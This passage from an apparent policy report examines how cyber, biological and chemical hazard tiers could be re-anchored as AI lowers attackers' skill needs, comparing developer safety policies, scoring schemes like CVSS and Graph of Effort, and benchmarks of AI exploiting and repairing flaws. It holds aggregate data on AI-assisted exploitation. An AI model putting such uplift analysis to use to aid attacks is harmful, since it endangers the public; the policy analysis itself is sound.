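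| OpenAI | It may weaken safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk. |
| Google | It may judge the added risk to be low if equally capable public models have weaker protections. |

It is better to judge a single release by how much it adds to the help attackers can already get. If they can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model hurts its legitimate users and protects few people. Anthropic made this argument when the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, one reason it gave was a broader version of the same argument, that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

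This argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, removing either model alone changes little, so each company can truthfully say its marginal risk is close to zero, even though removing both would make attacks much harder. The least careful company also lowers the standard for the rest. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival slows this decline but does not stop it.

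An absolute measure shows the combined effect, which is what a health agency or police force needs to know, since neither cares which company's model an attacker used. But once every leading model has passed the threshold, the tier no longer helps anyone choose between them. An absolute measure also cannot show a company what its own decision would change.

Absolute and marginal risk measure different things, so it makes sense to set tiers by absolute risk and to use marginal risk only when deciding about a release. Anthropic's policy comes close to this by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. But the company gave up a stronger commitment when it adopted this policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Mowshowitz argues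 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that dropping this requirement broke promises on which people had based important decisions.

### Whether the results reach hazard lists

Public bodies could use these tests to judge when the skill an attack requires no longer justifies a lower risk rating, but the policies set out no direct way to do this. Google aims to share relevant information, possibly including test results, with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. Neither commitment covers revising an agent list, a chemical schedule or an export threshold, and it is unclear whether any public body has used such results to revise one.

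An agency that wanted to use developers' tiers would also have trouble translating them into list entries, because a tier applies to a model, while a list entry applies to a pathogen, chemical or machine. The finding that a model may help novices with "known" biological threats does not identify which biological agents have become easier to misuse, and developers have good reason to keep such details out of public reports. The agency would need a confidential account of which obstacle the model had lowered, for whom and for which hazards.

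## Ways to re-anchor the tiers, and what each costs

A public body would have to decide which fact to base a tier on before it could use developers' test results to correct that tier. Published proposals include five options, each of which deals with the skill discount but brings a different problem.

| What the tier rests on | Failure it cures | Failure it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence alone | Duties that go out of date as AI improves | Crowded top tiers; burdens on research and trade |
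| Materials, access or exposure | Reliance on scarce skill | Burdens on legitimate buyers; blindness to hazards that travel as data |
| Observed misuse | Crowded top tiers | Late reaction |
| Difficulty, with a date and a review trigger | Late reaction | Unstable legal duties; dependence on confidential evaluations |
| Difficulty for an attacker with current AI | Ratings that assume an attacker without AI | Crowded top tiers; ratings that shift with each new model |

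### Consequence alone

An agency could ignore difficulty and ask only how much harm a hazard could do. For export controls, *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls* suggests listing the diseases that pathogens cause instead of the pathogens. Any organism that caused SARS would then need a licence, while a close relative that caused a different illness would not. Officials would no longer have to decide how closely an organism's genes must match those of a listed one.

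A new AI model would give no reason to amend a list based on disease severity, because severity does not depend on how many people know how to grow the organism. But such a list requires knowing which disease an organism causes, and for a newly engineered organism, nobody may know until people fall ill. Screening genetic sequences by what they do is an attempt to judge the consequences earlier. *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* considers this kind of screening a possible replacement for lists of names, and *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would use it to sort orders into tiers.

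The main drawback of rating flaws only by consequence is that it crowds the top tier. Suppose a company has 100 flaws that could each do grave damage, ten of them easy to exploit, and its engineers can fix 50 a week. If they know which ten are easy, they can fix those in the first week. If they rate only consequence and pick at random, about five of the ten will still be open after that week. AI makes knowledge about difficulty less reliable, but discarding all of it makes it harder to fix the easily exploited flaws first.

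Consequence is also hard to judge in software. ENISA (2026) warns that low-risk flaws can no longer be treated as harmless, because attackers can chain them into a working attack. Analysts who rate each flaw by what it can do alone will therefore rate some too low. They could instead rate each flaw by the worst chain it could join, but that would put a great many in the top tier.

Ratings crowd together more on scales with few values. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) had three language models score 56 attacks on language models under CVSS and three other schemes, then checked the reasoning. The scores varied little from one attack to another. The targets were AI systems, so the result is not evidence about attackers who use AI, but it shows how easily a coarse scale can give different attacks similar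 ratings.

### Materials, access and exposure

A tier can instead depend on something an attacker needs that advice can't supply. CISA did this in part when it made public exposure one of its four factors for patch deadlines, and DNA suppliers do it when they screen orders. An inspector can check whether a server can be reached from the internet or whether a laboratory has bought a machine.

The standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434, shows what happens when access decides everything. Breier and Hou point out that two of its three example methods always give an attack that needs physical access the lowest feasibility rating. One assigns the rating directly. The other borrows the exploitability formula from CVSS 3.1, where physical access has the value 0.20, so even the easiest physical attack scores only

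8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91

Anything up to 1.05 counts as Very low, so a key that a whole fleet shares, readable through an open connector meant for engineers, gets the same rating as a key inside an evaluated security chip. Requiring access protects little when potential attackers already have it. A car's owner has unlimited access to the car, and anyone can buy a spare unit and take it apart at leisure.

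Tiers based on exposure have a similar gap. ENISA describes attackers who get in through a trusted software update or a compromised open-source component, without passing the outer defences. A company that gives an internal machine a lower tier because outsiders cannot reach it has no protection against that route.

*Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises American rules and bills for a "static model of risk" built on pathogens, samples and laboratory access, when researchers can store DNA as data and do some experiments on a laptop. This is a good argument against controlling only materials, but a weaker one against controlling them at all, since someone who has only a file must still make or buy the organism before it can hurt anyone.

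This option probably holds up best of the five as skill becomes easier to acquire. The drawback is that legitimate buyers, who need the same materials and machines, must wait while somebody checks them.

### Observed misuse

Waiting for evidence of attacks, as the KEV catalog does, reduces crowding the most, because attackers use only a small share of the flaws they could use. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines*, the rules for the browser project behind Google Chrome, combine severity with evidence of misuse. A flaw's priority normally matches its severity, but evidence of a weaponised exploit or of real attacks moves it to the top priority whatever its severity, with a target of fixing it within seven days. A lack of such evidence doesn't lower the severity rating, whereas CVSS lets users lower a score when they know of no exploit.

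Relying on the KEV catalog means reacting late, because a newly discovered flaw is absent from it by definition, as the newsletter Resilient Cyber points out. Forecasting is supposed to fill the gap, and daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* reports that Anthropic has endorsed the Exploit Prediction Scoring System as a way to decide which flaws to patch first. More than 120 security vendors have adopted the system. Critics say it relies on lagging data and is already obsolete. Defenders quoted by CSO compare it to a weather forecast, which saves people from holding up an umbrella all the time. The comparison is fair as long as patterns of exploitation stay stable, and AI may be changing them.

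Observed misuse is a much worse anchor for pathogens and chemical weapons, because the first misuse could be catastrophic. It has still shaped those lists. According to *Pathogen Security*, the committee that chose the 42 agents and toxins on the first US select agent list, in 1997, considered whether anyone had already made weapons from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* calls the general pattern "whoops then fix", in which the government waits for something to go wrong and then uses whatever tool is most readily available.

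### Difficulty with a date and a review trigger

A scheme can keep difficulty as a factor if it regularly updates its estimates. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes tracking the cost of attacks the way statisticians track inflation, by pricing a basket of ordinary goods every month. Here the basket would contain typical attacks, and evaluators would keep measuring how much AI cuts the cost of each stage.

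To build the basket, the team analysed over 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attack patterns. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that had been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. Each bottleneck has its own tests, which compare the time and success rate with those of people working without AI. The results contribute to a "cost differential score" for the model.

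The team's results show why the date matters. In early 2025 it tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hard ones. The team concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale. Mythos Preview and its successors made that conclusion outdated within about a year. An agency that had written it into a rule without a date would now be wrongly relying on it. Recording the date and the test would have let the agency see that the test needed repeating.

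The trigger for reviewing a rating can be an event instead of a date. Breier and Hou propose rules for how much evidence a car maker needs before it may rate a hardware attack as difficult. A written argument is enough in some cases, for example if no attacker under consideration could carry out the attack, or if an easier attack that the car maker cannot prevent would do the same damage. The car maker records the argument and its assumptions, and reopens the decision after any of three kinds of event: a change in the vehicle's design or in the attackers under consideration, the identification of a new key or security decision that needs protecting, or the publication of an attack on the same family of components. The last trigger could fail because of AI, since an attacker who uses AI to work out the method privately has no reason to publish it.

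In biology, a measure of AI capability could serve as the trigger. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines a model's results on several biosecurity benchmarks into one score. An agency could promise to review its list whenever the best score passed a set level. But the index measures models, and Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that a model's score can rise much faster than a novice's success at the bench. A high score should therefore start a review, but the agency would need other evidence before changing anyone's duties.

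Dated difficulty keeps the most information of the five options, but it is the hardest to run. A laboratory cannot easily plan a building if its duties may change after the next benchmark. The evidence may also be secret, because publishing a finding that a particular hazard has become easier to misuse would help people who want to misuse it. The affected laboratories would then have to follow a rating they couldn't check.

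### Difficulty for an attacker who has AI

A rater can also keep difficulty as a factor but measure it against a different reference attacker. Secure Ideas' *Your Risk Framework Is Broken* proposes reviewing every high Attack Complexity rating in CVSS by hand and changing many of them to low. This would depart from FIRST's definition, which counts a security obstacle even if AI helps an attacker get past it quickly.

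Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, offer a method with fixed questions. It divides an attack into finding victims, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. For each step, the analyst asks:

1. Is there a ready-to-use AI model or tool? If so, the step scores 0.
2. If not, is there a dataset for training one? If so, it scores 1.
3. If not, can the attacker generate the data automatically? If so, it scores 2, and otherwise 3.

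The flaw's overall score is the lowest of the four:

GOE = min(score₁, score₂, score₃, score₄)

A low score means an attacker can easily use AI, so the flaw deserves higher priority. If a step does not apply, an analyst may skip it, and the formula then treats that step's score as infinite.

The main example is a 2025 flaw in the login page of a service-desk program. Finding victims scored 2, because no tool existed but an attacker could collect training data automatically. Preparation and delivery scored 0, because a language model could do the writing involved. Exploitation needed no further action, so the team skipped it:

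min(2, 0, 0, ∞) = 0

The flaw's CVSS score was 7.3 (High) under version 3.1 and 6.9 (Medium) under version 4.0. Mehra and colleagues suggest that analysts could cite the score of 0 as a reason to treat the flaw as more critical, but they don't say how much a low score should raise the CVSS score.

A second example, a flaw that lets someone with a local account crash a network switch, scored 3 because finding a victim takes physical access or a contact inside the organisation, and the team skipped the other three steps. The paper notes that simple automation would suit exploitation, one of the skipped steps, and elsewhere it counts easy rule-based automation as a 0. If the team had scored that step, this flaw would also have come out at 0.

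General-purpose models would probably push most scores to 0. The formula takes the minimum, so one easy step is enough, and almost every attack on software includes a step that consists of writing text or code. Even the exploitation step now often has a ready tool. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems 209 publicly disclosed memory-safety flaws, and the systems exploited 161, 167 and 201 of them. The systems had crash diagnostics to work from and only had to trigger each flaw's observable effects, which is easier than breaking into a protected machine. But the score depends only on whether a usable tool exists, so 201 of the 209 flaws (96%) would arguably score 0 on that step alone.

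If nearly every flaw scores 0, the score no longer helps anyone choose what to fix first. Mehra and colleagues expected many ties, since the score has only four possible values, and recommend breaking them with CVSS. With most flaws tied at 0, the ranking would depend almost entirely on CVSS.

The minimum is also a doubtful choice for an attack that needs every step to succeed. If AI can write a convincing message but can't get past the defence behind it, the attack fails, yet the flaw scores 0. The paper allows a weighted average instead, which would give the service-desk flaw a score of about 0.67 with equal weights.

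The method is also of limited use for judging skill discounts. It assumes an attacker with unlimited resources, full knowledge of the flaw and the ability to train AI models, so the score does not show what a novice could do. Mehra and colleagues also acknowledge that their design choices need empirical validation. Researchers would have to confirm real cases of AI-assisted exploitation, then check whether attackers exploit more flaws when more tools and datasets are available.

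Any scheme with an AI-equipped reference attacker must also specify which AI that attacker has. In July 2026, ENISA expected open-weight models to nearly match restricted frontier models within 9 to 12 months. A rating that assumes only public models could be too low within a year, while one that assumes the best restricted model may overstate what most attackers can do today.

### What defenders gain

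All five options assume that the old tiers are too low now that skill is easier to obtain. The conservative reply is that skill is easier for defenders to obtain too. The security company Recorded Future argues in *AI Hype vs. Reality* that AI has not changed the fundamentals of vulnerability management but is enlarging familiar problems, such as deciding what to patch and working through the backlog. The EU's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that existing AI, including open-source AI, can already strengthen defences. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expects that AI with expert skill could give small organisations capable defenders, though it could also give many more attackers the expertise of the most advanced groups.

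The reasoning is arithmetically sound. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 10% succeed, giving 100 successful attacks. If AI doubles the attempts and better defences halve the success rate, there are still 100. If defences only cut the success rate to 8%, there are 160. The outcome therefore depends on how much defenders gain compared with attackers. Heldt and colleagues measured part of this by also asking the same three systems to repair the 209 flaws.

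| AI system | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired | Repair minus attack, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

The lead for repair in the last row could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more, so nearly all of its advantage was in attack.

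Heldt and colleagues also tested seven systems in five private software environments, which included undisclosed flaws. Average repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three, and in two of those three no system earned any credit for repair. The systems did better at repairing cryptographic weaknesses than at attacking them. The two tasks have different standards for success, so the gaps measure advantage only roughly, but they make it hard to claim that either attackers or defenders gain everywhere.

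A repair may also fail later. In 92 of 524 tests in which a defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit worked, although some of these tests ran before the defender had finished. In a separate contest, the attacker could read the defender's changes before responding, and the defender won only 2 of 117 rounds. The attacker also won whenever the repair broke the program, so that figure overstates how often attackers got around a sound patch. Of 12 repairs in the private environments that the AI systems described as complete, nine fell short. The AI systems worked alone in all of these cases, and a human engineer who reviewed the patches would presumably catch some of the failures.

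Defenders must then install the fixes. ENISA expects large organisations to adapt faster than small ones, which lack money and skills. It also warns that an automated attack may leave only minutes to respond, which is too little time for the committees that approve changes to computer systems. One company told ENISA that its catalogued vulnerabilities rose from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used frontier AI tools. Finding those flaws before attackers do helps the company, but its customers are safer only once the fixes reach them.

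The conservative case is therefore a good reason not to raise every rating automatically, but it does not justify keeping an old skill discount. That discount lowers a hazard's rating because attackers lack skill, and better defences do not make attackers less skilled again. If an organisation has a defence that works, a scheme can give credit for that defence directly. Heldt and colleagues tested only software, so a biosecurity official can learn very little from their results about whether vaccines or detection will keep up.

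### Who can change a tier, and how fast

The choice of anchor depends partly on who would have to keep it current.

| Who decides | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A company | OpenAI's change of Astra from a possible to a definite Critical rating | 25 days |
| An agency, by directive | CISA's patch deadlines | Binding 180 days after issue |
| A standards process with government adoption | The EU's attack-potential rules for security boxes | 7 months from draft to adoption |
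| An agency, by formal rule-making | The US select agent list | A review every two years, then the rule-making |
| An agency, by guidance | US guidance on screening DNA orders | 13 years between versions |
| Treaty members | The 2019 additions to Schedule 1 | Nearly 20 months from proposal to effect |

CISA could move quickly because it already had the power to give orders to civilian agencies. Other programmes could follow without a new law, and FedRAMP (2026) announced its matching timetable for cloud providers six days after the directive. CISA also kept the details in separate guidance, which it intends to update on a rolling basis, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

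Agencies aren't always fast, though. Besides the 13 years for DNA screening guidance, the Federation of American Scientists counts ten years to modernise the oversight of research that could be misused. It wants government to put oversight under a single body and treat it "like software, with version control". It estimates that such a body could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months. That figure is a guess, since the body doesn't exist, and the Federation is advocating for its creation.

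Legislatures can do things agencies cannot, such as extending DNA screening to companies that take no federal money, but they are slow to pass laws and slow to revise them. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require the White House to identify gaps in biosecurity oversight and plan how to close them. Passing it would start the reorganisation, but the new rules would come later.

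Groups of governments also have trouble coordinating changes. When *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls* appeared, the United States had added one pathogen to its export list that Britain and the Australia Group had not. Omissions can also spread from one list to another. For example, the committee behind the first US select agent list picked its agents from the Australia Group's list.

AI has been changing faster than most of these bodies can act. If cyber capabilities kept doubling at the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, they would grow about 2.4-fold in the 180 days between CISA's directive and its deadline, and about 34-fold between reviews held two years apart. Nobody has shown that biological capabilities grow at that rate. But a body that meets every two years would struggle to keep any estimate of attacker skill current. It therefore has more reason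 than CISA to choose an anchor that AI doesn't change, such as consequence or quantity.

Fast changes also have drawbacks. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models cut off every user without published evidence. The slow procedure for chemical schedules at least gives every member state time to study a proposal and object. Some schemes get some of the benefits of both by setting the duty in an instrument that is slow to change and leaving the technical detail to one that can change faster. The new US policy on DNA screening does this by relying on NIST's standards for the detail.
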